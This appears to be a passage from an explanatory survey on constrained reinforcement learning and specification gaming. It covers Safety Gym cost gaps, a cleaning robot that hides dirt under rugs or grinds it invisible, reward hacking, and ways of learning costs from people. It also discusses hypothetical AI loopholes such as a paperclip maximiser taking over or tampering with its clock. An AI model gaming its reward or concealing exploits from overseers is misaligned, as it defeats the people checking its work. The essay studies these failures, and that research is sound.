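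The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed coefficient c. Its graph is an arch, with its lowest points at the ends. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but has the worst possible cosine. At c = 1 the two ends tie at a score of 1, while π/6 scores about 1.37, so the correct answer is not among the tied solutions, unlike in the robot example. Using the proper Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, as the coefficient makes π/6 the highest point of the arch and therefore the worst choice.

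Ramirez and colleagues could still find the solution at every limit they tested by adjusting the multiplier as they optimized, but only with an update rule that had enough damping, similar to the controller Stooke and colleagues used to reduce oscillation.

The gap in the cosine problem doesn't contradict the zero-gap result, because the problem requires a single value of x, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can randomise. A fair coin toss between 0 and π/2 has an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit on average, and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. The cosine problem has no gap either if mixtures are allowed.

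Non-convexity can therefore affect a neural policy in a few ways. The network may be unable to represent the right mixture, for instance because it always outputs a single action. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap becomes arbitrarily small for networks flexible enough to approximate any policy closely, but a particular network may not be that flexible. Their equivalence also concerns the best policy that exists, while gradient-based training may get stuck at a worse one, with or without constraints. Finally, some requirements apply to each network individually. For example, Ramirez and colleagues' sparsity experiment limits the number of active weights, and a mixture of networks could meet that limit on average while half of them are too large for the device.

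For an ordinary limit on average cost, a designer can also train two networks and randomly choose which one to run at the start of each episode. Adjusting the odds gives exactly any mixture of their average rewards and costs. However, one of the networks may exceed the limit whenever it runs, because the limit applies only to the average across episodes.

The tie at a weight of 6 may also be less of a problem in practice. Many training algorithms add a small bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. With one standard form of this bonus, the robot's chance of crossing falls smoothly as the penalty increases. If the bonus has a weight of 1, that chance reaches one in four at a fixed penalty of about 7.1. A fixed penalty can then give the permitted behaviour, although the designer still has to find the right value.

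### A threshold is not a strict priority

People sometimes describe a constraint as putting safety first. This is true only up to the limit. Under a strict priority ordering, the agent would first make the cost as low as possible and use the reward only to break ties. The delivery robot would behave quite differently under the two rules, and differently again under a fixed penalty, if the reward for the fast route went up:

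| Rule | Fast route worth 10 | Fast route worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 7 per crossing | never crosses | always crosses |
| Limit of 0.25 crossings per run | crosses on 1 run in 4 | crosses on 1 run in 4 |
| Strict priority for low cost | never crosses | never crosses |

Setting the limit to zero gives the same behaviour as a strict priority if zero cost is achievable. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip and carry it into the courtyard from the slow route, no policy meets a limit of zero and the constrained problem has no solution. The strict priority still has a solution, which is to cross the courtyard as rarely as possible.

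A strict priority also breaks continuity, one of the classic axioms. If the robot prefers a good safe route to a poor safe route, and prefers both to the fast one, continuity requires some gamble between the good route and the fast route to be exactly as good as the poor one. Under a strict priority no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-million chance of crossing outweighs any difference in reward. But in a given environment with bounded rewards and finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty can produce the same behaviour. This suggests that a designer who wants a strict priority may not need constraints.

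Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, develop this idea. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, whatever the rewards for the task. They then look for a reward to assign to unsafe states that will make the optimal policy safe, and arrive at

(lowest reward − highest reward) × diameter ÷ controllability,

or the lowest reward itself if that is smaller. The diameter is the longest expected time to finish an episode under any policy that is sure to finish. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and it shrinks as the environment becomes more random. The penalty therefore has to be larger when episodes can drag on, because an agent might otherwise end one early by entering an unsafe state, and when the agent's choices make little difference to its safety.

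This formula is harsher than necessary in at least some cases, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes. For the two-route robot, it replaces the fast route's reward of 10 with −6, when any value below 4 would make the slow route better. Excessive penalties can also slow learning, as they did in the team's own experiment with a small grid containing lava, where low penalties led agents into the lava.

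The diameter and controllability of a complicated environment are hard to compute, so the algorithm estimates the penalty as it learns. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) track the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and use the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. They report that it produces safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

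In the 2023 version, they compared this approach with CPO and a Lagrangian method on a modified Safety Gym task in which touching a hazard ended the episode. They set the limit for the constrained methods to zero, the best value they found. They report that the earlier methods often violated their constraints, while agents with the learned penalty could finish tasks and avoid hazards. This is evidence that constrained algorithms aren't always the best way to make an agent avoid something altogether. We can learn little from it about requirements that allow some violations, because the new algorithm has no setting for "one run in four" and would teach the delivery robot never to cross.

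Nangue Tasse and colleagues also object that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so the designer would do better to improve the reward than to add a second signal. But their algorithm needs a second signal too, a simple one that marks which transitions are unsafe.

### The same cost function either way

In online discussions of Safety Gym in 2019 and 2020, alignment researchers described constraints in two ways. On one view, a constraint is part of the training objective, specified a little differently, so using one is mostly a way of getting the objective right, though it can also make exploration safer. On the other, the point of a constraint is to spare the designer from tuning a number for the trade-off, which they must do if the requirement is part of the reward. On this second view, the algorithms also don't discourage exploration as such, but help the agent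 explore better, so that it doesn't crash into a wall again after learning that walls are off limits.

The mathematics supports both the view that a constraint is only a penalty and the view that it is something more. Like a penalty, a constraint is part of the training objective, and an agent can learn aims that differ from that objective however the designer writes it. But a constraint can also require a mixture of policies that no fixed penalty singles out, though in practice it probably matters more that using a constraint reduces tuning.

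None of these methods corrects a bad cost function, because the same C(π) appears in the penalised score, the constraint and the Lagrangian. If C(π) counts courtyard crossings and the robot finds a short cut through a playground, the short cut has a cost of zero whatever the penalty or limit. A strict priority for low cost would send the robot through the playground every time.

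## Does a hand-written cost function only move the specification problem?

The designer of the delivery robot could have put a cost on the playground too, but only after thinking of it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty in their reply to critics. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward function and usually cost functions, and a mistake in the costs can also make the agent unsafe. Critics therefore raise the relocation objection, which is that constraints only move the alignment problem around.

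Ray and colleagues accept the modest form of this objection, which is that someone must still specify the costs. The stronger form is that a reward and a cost together are no easier to get right than a reward alone.

Even an algorithm that enforces its limits perfectly can produce a bad policy in two ways. The cost function may omit a harm, in which case the agent can cause that harm and stay within every limit. Or the costs may be correct while the reward is a poor proxy for the task. For example, a delivery robot that earns a point for each parcel it scans could scan the same parcel all day without ever crossing the courtyard or delivering anything.

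Ray and colleagues point out that suitable cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, so neither failure comes from a limit on what can be expressed. But someone has to think of the harm and find a way to measure it.

### A vase that costs nothing

Safety Gym deliberately leaves a few collisions out of its cost function. At the first difficulty level of the Goal task, entering a danger area has a cost, but hitting the one vase in the scene does not. At the same level of the Push task, the robot can hit a pillar without incurring a cost. At the second level, hitting a vase or a pillar does have a cost.

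Ray and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its reward, its cost per episode and its average cost over training. Breaking the vase adds nothing to either cost measure, so an agent could get a perfect safety score while breaking it in every episode. Limiting cost could even make the agent more likely to break the vase. The danger areas are circles that the robot can drive across, and the vase is an object it can push aside. If the shortest way around a danger area goes through the vase, a tight cost limit gives the robot a reason to go that way.

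The test suite lets its users decide which objects have a cost, so this gap isn't a flaw in the suite. A similar gap at the second level is easier to miss. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the cost to 1 at any step with one or more unsafe interactions. A robot that is already in a danger area can therefore hit a vase during the same step at no extra cost. The suite has an option to add up the separate costs, which would fix this.

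### Correct costs and a flawed reward

Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still hack its reward. Singha makes the same criticism of CPO, which assumes the constraints are correct and does not address a misleading reward.

In Singha's grid experiments, the reward is deliberately misleading. Agents get 10 points for reaching the goal, but they also get 4 points for each visit to a trap square, which the designer wants them to avoid. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, an unconstrained agent made about 4,290 trap visits in its last 100 training episodes, and an agent trained with CPO made about 4,301. Both averaged about 166 points per episode, and 43 trap visits per episode at 4 points each would account for all of that.

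How much we can learn about constraints from this result depends on which cost CPO had to limit. If the cost counted trap visits, CPO failed to enforce the limit. If the cost didn't count them, the agent had no reason to avoid the traps, and the result illustrates Singha's argument but doesn't test it.

Singha's own remedy discounts rewards that may be unreliable. It compares several estimates of an action's value, along with the ratings of three simulated human annotators, and lowers the action's score when they disagree. Trap visits fell to 274, but the average reward also fell, to 1.23. Since the goal is worth 10, the agent may often have missed the goal as well.

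The remedy also assumes that wrong rewards tend to be uncertain. If a cleaning robot hides the rubbish and several people rate its work from the same camera image, they may all agree that the room is clean, and the method would then discount their ratings very little. Singha proposes combining the method with constraints, so that each covers a failure the other misses.

### A cleaning robot that fools its sensor

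A designer who knows how an agent exploits its reward can put a cost on the exploit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tries this with a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid. Four squares are dirty and one holds a bin. A cheap sensor counts the squares that are empty or covered by a rug, so the count starts at 20 and can reach 24.

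The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin one piece at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The reading rises by one as soon as the robot picks up or covers a piece. The true reward is one point for each piece that reaches the bin, but the robot never receives this reward in training.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. Their sensor readings were nearly the same, averaging 24 for the policy that covered all the dirt and 23.9 for the one that took dirt to the bin, but their true rewards averaged 0 and 3.6.

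Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, on a single layout. After 500 episodes with the sensor's reward, the robot ended with a reading of 23 and delivered nothing. For a second robot, Osei added a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt and a cost of 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. After 800 episodes, this robot also reached a reading of 23, but covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

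This is a clear improvement but weak evidence about constraints. Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, but the weight on cost stayed at 2.0 throughout training and there was no threshold, so the method used a fixed penalty. Osei also built the gap between the sensor and the true goal into the environment and wrote the cost to target both ways of exploiting it, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer would have thought of these exploits beforehand.

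The second robot also learned from 20 episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version of the method, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. Much of the information about what the designer wanted may have come from the demonstrations, which only someone who knew what honest cleaning looks like could produce.

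The robot hadn't completely stopped abandoning dirt, either. Osei describes its final policy as free of abandonment, but also reports a total cost of 1 with no covering. By the cost's definition, the robot must have been holding a piece of dirt when time ran out. The fourth piece was still on the floor.

Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to clumsy movement near the edges of the grid, which is plausible. But discounting also weakens the penalty for abandoning dirt. Training discounts later rewards by 5% per step, so a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps after a pickup counts for less than the one point the pickup earned. The robot would still do better to deliver the dirt, but picking it up and keeping it can be worth more than leaving it alone.

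The same cost can apply to an honest robot that is merely slow. On average, the honest hand-written policy raised the sensor reading by 3.9 but delivered only 3.6 pieces, so it too was sometimes still holding dirt at the end.

### What an exact cost already contains

Osei considers what can happen to each piece of dirt and proves that the cost in this environment exactly measures the gap between the sensor and the true goal. The last row of this table describes a hypothetical addition to Osei's environment.

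| What happens to a piece of dirt | Rise in sensor reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot grinds it into invisible dust | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first four rows, the rise in the sensor reading equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all four pieces of dirt gives, for any policy and any episode:

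rise in sensor reading = true reward + cost.

Osei reports that the identity held for both trained robots. The figures for the first robot are slightly inconsistent, since a final reading of 23 means a rise of 3, but the check of the identity lists a rise of 2. The proof doesn't depend on these figures.

If the cost stays at or below K in every episode, the true reward in each episode, not just on average, must be at least the rise in the reading minus K. Osei didn't train a robot with such a cap, but suggests enforcing one by ending the episode or blocking actions once the cost reaches K. This would take some care, because the cost for abandoned dirt arrives only at the last step, when it is too late to block anything.

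The identity also supports the relocation objection. Rearranged, it says that the true reward is the rise in the sensor reading minus the cost. With a weight λ on the cost, the total that the robot maximises (leaving out discounting and the small bonuses Osei used to speed up learning) is therefore

rise in sensor reading − λ × cost = true reward − (λ − 1) × cost.

At λ = 1, this is the true reward. A designer who can write the exact cost function can therefore recover the true objective by subtraction, without a constraint. Osei withholds the true reward to imitate situations where nobody can measure it. But a robot that records when it covers dirt and whether it is carrying any could presumably record its deliveries too. The cost function supplies exactly the information about the task that the sensor was missing.

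### One more exploit

Now suppose the robot can also grind dirt into dust too fine for the sensor to see. The square looks empty, so the reading rises by one. The robot hasn't covered anything and isn't carrying anything, so the cost is zero. The identity becomes:

rise in sensor reading = true reward + cost + pieces ground to dust.

Suppose the designer caps the cost at zero. The robot could still grind up all four pieces and deliver none. The designer would see a sensor reading of 24 and a cost of 0, the same as if the robot had cleaned the room perfectly. The original guarantee, that a robot raising the reading by 4 must have delivered all four pieces, would not hold.

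Training would favour grinding over delivering dirt to the bin. Both earn a point per piece, but a robot that delivers dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up the next piece. With Osei's discount rate, a five-step detour makes the next point worth about 23% less. As with the short cut through the playground, neither a higher penalty nor a Lagrange multiplier would help, because the cost function assigns no cost to grinding.

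When a designer blocks one bad way of getting reward, the agent takes the closest one still open, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". A human reviewer can miss such strategies, just as a written cost function can. A discussion under a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, raises this problem for a proposal in which a human adviser keeps an AI out of trouble. If the AI's goal is to make paperclips, the adviser might approve a complicated gadget without realising that it is a self-replicating robot that turns everything into paperclips.

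### Are prohibitions easier to write than goals?

Ray and colleagues' most direct reply to the objection that cost functions only move the specification problem is that people don't have to write the costs by hand. They note that much alignment research tries to avoid hand-written safety rules, because such rules can fail to penalise some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it. They regard constraints as compatible with this work, since a technique that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. This shows that the objection isn't specific to constraints, but it doesn't help a designer who does write the costs by hand. Whether learned costs omit fewer harms than hand-written ones is a separate, empirical question.

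Their conjecture about "do"s and "don't"s is more useful to that designer. "Do not strike a human" is much shorter than a full description of a well-assembled product. If prohibitions are generally shorter and more stable than goals, moving part of the specification into costs reduces the total work, and the strong form of the objection is wrong.

The cleaning robot is a counterexample because its goal needs only one condition, that dirt reaches the bin. The prohibitions needed two, and grinding would add a third. The list gets long because each prohibition covers one method, and there may be many ways to make a floor look clean. "Do not strike a human" can be short because it prohibits a result, however the robot causes it.

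A designer could also give the cleaning robot a rule about results, such as that no dirt may disappear from the sensor's view without reaching the bin. But checking that rule would require an instrument that tracks the dirt itself, and a designer who had one wouldn't need the cheap sensor. Short prohibitions are most useful when the bad result is easier to detect than success at the task. For example, a robot can often detect a collision even when it can't check whether it has assembled a product correctly.

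The line between "do"s and "don't"s may also be less clear than the conjecture suggests. Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, tentatively predicted a smooth spectrum between things people want and things they don't. A robot arm that crashes into a table has obviously had an accident, but some movements merely wear out the arm faster than others, and a designer would like to avoid those too. A cost function can represent wear, because costs don't have to be yes or no. But the designer then has to weigh wear against the work the arm could do, which isn't much like setting a simple prohibition.

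Even if prohibitions are no shorter than goals, sharing them between tasks makes each correction more useful. If engineers discover that "do not strike a human" fails to cover dropping a shelf on someone, they can correct the rule once for every robot that uses it, whereas correcting the reward for one product helps only that product. The shared list of prohibitions could improve over time, even if it is never complete.

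### What an incomplete list can do

An incomplete list of harms can still prevent the harms that are on it. Osei's second robot did not cover up any dirt, and a Safety Gym robot has a reason to avoid danger areas even when it can hit the vase without penalty. How much this helps depends on why the agent was causing the harm.

Breaking a vase is usually a side effect. The robot gains only a shorter path from it, so a cost on breaking vases makes the robot go around them. This reduces total harm unless the detour causes some other harm, as the delivery robot's shortcut through the playground might.

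Covering dirt is different because it is how the robot earns its reward. If the cost function penalises covering heavily enough, training will favour the next easiest way to make squares stop looking dirty, since the robot still earns a point for each one. If the next easiest way is delivering the dirt, the cost function has solved the problem. If it is grinding the dirt in, the room is as dirty as before, and the designer has lost a visible clue, because a rug in the middle of the floor might have made someone suspicious.

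Some researchers have looked for ways to discourage side effects without listing them. Ray and colleagues mention methods that favour solutions with little impact on the surroundings, and others that infer people's preferences from how they have arranged a room. For instance, an intact vase on a table suggests that people have taken care not to break it. A cost function of this kind might protect a vase that the designer forgot. It would probably do less to stop a robot from grinding dirt, since cleaning also changes the room and grinding may disturb little else.

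### Closing loopholes one at a time

Online debates about AI risk often take the form of a game. One person proposes a goal for a very capable AI, such as making as many paperclips as possible without displeasing anyone. Another replies that the AI could meet this goal by injecting everyone with a drug that makes them happy. The first person forbids injections, the second suggests knockout gas, and after a few more rounds they agree that adding constraints is pointless.

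Some participants object that this conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that the chance of a catastrophe stays high however many constraints people add. If each constraint leaves only loopholes that are harder to exploit, adding constraints is more like debugging a program. The designer only needs the remaining loopholes to be beyond the system's abilities or more trouble to exploit than doing the task properly.

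The cleaning robot shows how this could work. If grinding a piece of dirt takes one step, the robot will grind. If it takes 20 steps and a trip to the bin takes five, the robot can clear the floor sooner by delivering the dirt, even though the cost function still assigns no cost to grinding. The designer therefore needs to block only the exploits that are easier than doing the task as intended.

People who make this argument suggest combining several limits. For example, an AI might be told to make up to a million paperclips within a year for less than $10,000, without causing anyone's death or substantially shortening anyone's life. The AI would then gain little extra reward from taking over the world, and would have little time to do it.

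Others reply that severe limits make an AI less useful. A system that considers only the next minute is unlikely to plan well for the long term, and developers might prefer a rival system without the restriction. But even generous limits help. A cap of a trillion paperclips would barely restrict a manufacturer, but it removes most of what an AI could gain by turning the whole universe into paperclips.

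Some of the limits in this example are easier to specify than others. Ordinary instruments or accounts can track the number of paperclips, the budget and the deadline, although a capable system might tamper with the clock. The limit on indirectly shortening someone's life brings back much of the original specification problem, because deciding whether an action did so requires predicting what would have happened otherwise.

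The argument shows that finding one loophole, or even several, doesn't prove that constraints are useless, but it doesn't show that they reduce the chance of catastrophe to an acceptable level. The chance depends on which loopholes remain and how good the system is at finding and using them, so a list that is adequate for one system may be inadequate for a more capable one.

### Traffic lights and open-ended tasks

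Software engineers already close loopholes in systems where a mistake could kill someone. Pushmeet Kohli, a researcher at DeepMind, sees this as a model for AI safety. In an interview that the Alignment Newsletter summarised in 2019, he compared flaws in AI systems to bugs in programs. If a program controls something like a traffic light, engineers can search for inputs that make it fail, or prove mathematically that it always meets a stated condition. Kohli wants similar tools for machine learning. He thinks working out what to verify is a major challenge, but not one unique to advanced AI.

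Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, likes the comparison but thinks it leaves out an important difference. Mistakes with either traffic lights or advanced AI can be extremely harmful. For traffic lights, he guesses that engineers can state the safety conditions formally, perhaps that two crossing streams of traffic never have a green light at the same time. For advanced AI, he thinks nobody can formally specify what people want. He expects that Kohli would disagree that this is a difference in kind, though he isn't sure why.

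Shah offers this as an opinion. Traffic lights and advanced AI are two ends of a range, and Osei's gridworld is close to the traffic-light end because its program determines everything that can happen to a piece of dirt. A table can therefore list every outcome, and an engineer who adds a new action can check whether the identity still holds. Nobody could write a complete table for a household robot, which might push dirt under a sofa, tip it out of a window or do something its designer never imagined.

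A single system can also have requirements of both kinds. A delivery robot's courtyard crossings are easy to count, but a requirement not to frighten people is much harder to write as a cost function. For requirements like that, Kohli points to research on how a system could learn the specification.

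## Can the costs be learned from people instead of written by hand?

People can often recognise a harm that they couldn't define. Perhaps nobody knows how to write a cost function for frightening people, but anyone watching a delivery robot rush up behind a pedestrian can see the pedestrian jump. If an algorithm could turn such judgements into a cost function, designers would not have to list every harm in advance. Learning costs from people is therefore the main answer to the relocation objection. Researchers have tried learning them from the behaviour of careful experts, from labels and comparisons of an agent's runs, and from rules or examples in natural language.

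### Inferring a rule from what experts avoid

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning works out the constraints the expert was obeying. To find these constraints, the algorithm looks for behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists driving, robot control and sports analytics among the method's applications.

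Suppose a human courier delivers parcels near the delivery robot's courtyard and always walks around it. The algorithm knows the reward, which is for fast delivery, and has records of the courier's trips. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a robot on the reward alone, and the robot cuts across the courtyard.
2. It looks for a cost function that is high where the robot goes and low where the courier goes, and so puts a cost on the courtyard.
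3. It retrains the robot with constrained reinforcement learning, allowing it no more cost than the courier incurs. The robot finds the short cut through the playground.
4. The courier never walks through the playground either, so the algorithm puts a cost there too. It repeats the cycle until no available cost function separates the robot from the courier.

Write J(π, c) for the expected total of a cost function c under a policy π. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the objective for the second step is to choose the c that maximises

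J(robot's policy, c) − J(expert's policy, c).

Nobody had to think of the playground in advance here, because the robot revealed the gap in the cost function by exploiting it. This is an advantage over a hand-written list, provided the robot finds the shortcut in training and not after deployment.

However, many constraints can explain the same trips. If the algorithm may use any cost function, it can put a cost on every paving stone the courier never stepped on, and the robot can then only copy the courier. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes a rival method that deliberately treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and limits the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated runs. The paper's own method uses demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. If couriers on different rounds together use every street but never enter the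 playground, the playground is probably off limits.

The inference also depends on knowing what the courier wanted. If the courier goes around the courtyard to pass a favourite café, an algorithm that assumes couriers care only about speed will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the reward is fully known and that all the experts have the same preferences. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns separate preferences for each group and constraints shared by all groups. Couriers who don't care about the café and cross the courtyard could then show that crossing it is permitted.

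Even with a known reward, the algorithm may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree. The algorithm learns the larger set of states from which the expert could no longer avoid hitting the tree, rather than the tree's location. That set depends on how well the expert's vehicle steers and brakes, so a constraint learned from cyclists would probably be too lenient for a lorry.

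### Labelling the agent's own runs

Demonstrations aren't always available. For instance, a person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot arm built differently from a human one. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) instead show an evaluator recordings of the agent's training runs. The evaluator marks each segment of a recording as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and the algorithm must infer which steps were unsafe.

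Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that taking action a in state s is safe. The probability that a segment of k steps is safe is then

p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(sₖ, aₖ).

The obvious approach is to choose the estimates that make the evaluator's labels most likely. But the product collapses towards zero in long segments, which makes training unstable. If each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is already below 1%. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. In the ideal case, its estimate is

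p(s, a) = appearances in safe segments ÷ appearances in all labelled segments.

The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 80 runs and the evaluator marks the 30 that cross the courtyard as unsafe. The courtyard appears only in unsafe runs, so its estimate is 0 and it gets a cost. The customer's door appears in all 80 runs, of which 50 are safe, so its estimate is 0.625 and it gets no cost. But if the robot passes a harmless gate in all 30 unsafe runs and only 10 safe ones, the gate has an estimate of 0.25, so it gets a cost too.

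If the labels are correct, the learned cost errs only by treating safe steps as unsafe, because an unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes that the labelled data covers every state, which is hard to achieve outside a small environment.

They tested the method on simulated robots and cars. A script with access to the true cost stood in for the evaluator, and the algorithm was given the threshold. In seven tasks with a limit of zero, the script gave one label per run, and the algorithm needed about 650 to 4,200 labels. In six of these tasks, the trained agents broke the true constraint on 0.01% to 1.9% of steps.

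Tasks with small obstacles needed far more labels, because the robot touches them so briefly that a label for a whole run does little to identify which step was unsafe. The script therefore labelled every step. For one robot in the Goal task, this meant 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million labels. People could not realistically supply that many. The trained agents stayed within the cost limit in three of the four obstacle tasks. In the fourth, their average cost was 41.25 against a limit of 40, and an agent trained on the true cost also went slightly over.

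Chirra and colleagues also used cost functions learned with a simple robot called Point to train a four-legged robot called Doggo, without new labels. In the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40, Doggo's true cost averaged 37.3 with the learned cost function and 40.9 with the true one. Its average reward was lower with the learned function, at 1.20 compared with 1.45. In the Circle task, where the robot must stay between two boundaries, Doggo broke the constraint on fewer than 1% of steps with either cost function.

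This is encouraging, but Ray and colleagues' 2019 conjecture was about carrying prohibitions over to new tasks, and here only the robot's body changed. To make the transfer possible, Chirra and colleagues also left the robot's own motion sensors out of the cost function's inputs, so a rule about speed would probably not carry over.

### Asking which run is safer

An evaluator can also compare two runs and pick the safer one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train cost models for chatbots. If the runs have total learned costs C₁ and C₂, the model gives

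P(the evaluator prefers run 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)),

so the evaluator is more likely to prefer run 1 the lower its cost is relative to run 2's. Training adjusts the cost function to make the evaluator's actual choices as likely as possible.

Comparisons alone don't show where the limit lies, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also collects a safe or unsafe label for each run. It treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, and sets that run's learned cost to zero.

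A learned cost function can rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose four runs have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 30, which is over the limit. A learned cost function might score the runs as −15, −10, −5 and +10 relative to the limit, when the last score should be +70. This ranks the runs correctly and marks only the last one as unsafe, which is also correct, but the average score is −5, so the policy appears to be within the limit. Many safety tasks do have a few runs with very high costs, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where more are likely.

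To correct this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone". Training pushes the scores of unsafe runs above a positive margin, rather than just above zero, so bad runs count for more in the average. They compared the methods on six simulated robot tasks. Each method that learned its costs was allowed 20,000 queries, which a script answered using the true cost. The table gives the average true cost of the trained agents in the three navigation tasks.

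| Task | Limit | True cost known | Comparisons, no dead zone | Comparisons, dead zone | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

Agents trained without a dead zone exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, while those trained with one never exceeded it. Chirra and colleagues' method had the lowest costs but made little progress on the tasks. In Goal, its average reward was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the dead-zone method. Li and colleagues attribute the low reward to labeling long segments, which makes harmless steps look unsafe.

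The Button results also show that a more accurate cost function can be less safe. The version without a dead zone classified 82% of runs correctly, compared with 80% for the version with one, but it led to a much higher true cost.

The designer must also choose the margin, which sets the size of the dead zone. A margin of 1 worked well, while a margin of 2 made the agents too cautious. However, the algorithm adjusts the margin during training by comparing the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe with the share the evaluator marks as unsafe.

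A more serious problem for real applications is that the first 18,000 questions were about runs sampled from an agent that already used the true cost. No such agent exists when nobody can write down the true cost, and the available runs might be much less informative. Li and colleagues also assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes, and they learn and use each cost function in the same task, so they don't test whether it transfers to other tasks.

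### Rules and examples in language

Someone who can't program a cost function may still be able to write a rule such as "do not reveal private data". In some methods, a language model interprets the rule and the algorithm turns the result into a cost. This saves programming, but the designer still has to think of the rule.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning the rules from text examples of good and bad behaviour. A bad example might be a chatbot that gives a wrong answer and insults the user. Their algorithm fits a reward function and cost functions that make the good examples likely and the bad ones unlikely, then uses these functions to train the agent.

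Their experiment is much simpler than this proposal. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid and receives its position as a sentence. One square is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous partway through training. The agent learns a score for each combination of square and move, which estimates how likely the move is to lead into danger. The scores form a table of 100 numbers, not a rule in words. The reward is given, and the algorithm subtracts the score with a weight of 0.5, so the method is a fixed-weight penalty with no threshold.

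| Cost used in training | Danger entries per episode, before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Hand-written | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Learned | 0.83 | 1.52 |

The learned cost seems to help, though the gap between it and the hand-written cost is small compared with the variation between trials. Each of the three agents reached the goal safely in less than a quarter of episodes.

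Chua and colleagues also used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the agent. With the learned cost, it never entered a danger square but reached the goal only 20% of the time. With the hand-written cost, it reached the goal 90% of the time and entered danger squares fewer than 0.1 times per episode. Their reported spread for the 20% figure fits an agent that always succeeded in two of the ten trials and never in the other eight. An agent can avoid all danger by walking into the wall at its starting corner, so the zero violation rate may not mean that this one had learned to navigate safely.

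Chua and colleagues don't say how many demonstrations they used. The agent kept learning from new demonstrations after the second danger square appeared, so the experiment shows some ability to adapt when someone supplies new examples. It doesn't test whether a learned cost transfers without them.

### What people can't show or label

The robot that grinds dirt into invisible dust poses a different problem for each of these sources of information. Human cleaners never grind dirt into dust, so their demonstrations contain no examples of it. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations could still put a cost on grinding, because the robot does it and the cleaners don't. But it could just as easily forbid a harmless new way of cleaning. Demonstrations alone don't show whether people didn't do something because it was wrong or because they never thought of it.

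An evaluator who watches recordings may mark the run as safe because the floor looks clean after the robot grinds the dirt. When the cost is learned from labels, people don't have to predict the harm, but they still have to notice it.

Labels also cover only what the agent has already done. Chirra and colleagues' algorithm uses the evaluator's time well by asking for labels on runs that enter unfamiliar states, but a robot still has to break a vase before anyone can label that unsafe. This is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot working among people. In some earlier methods, a person stops the robot or takes control just before it does harm, but this requires someone to watch it all the time.

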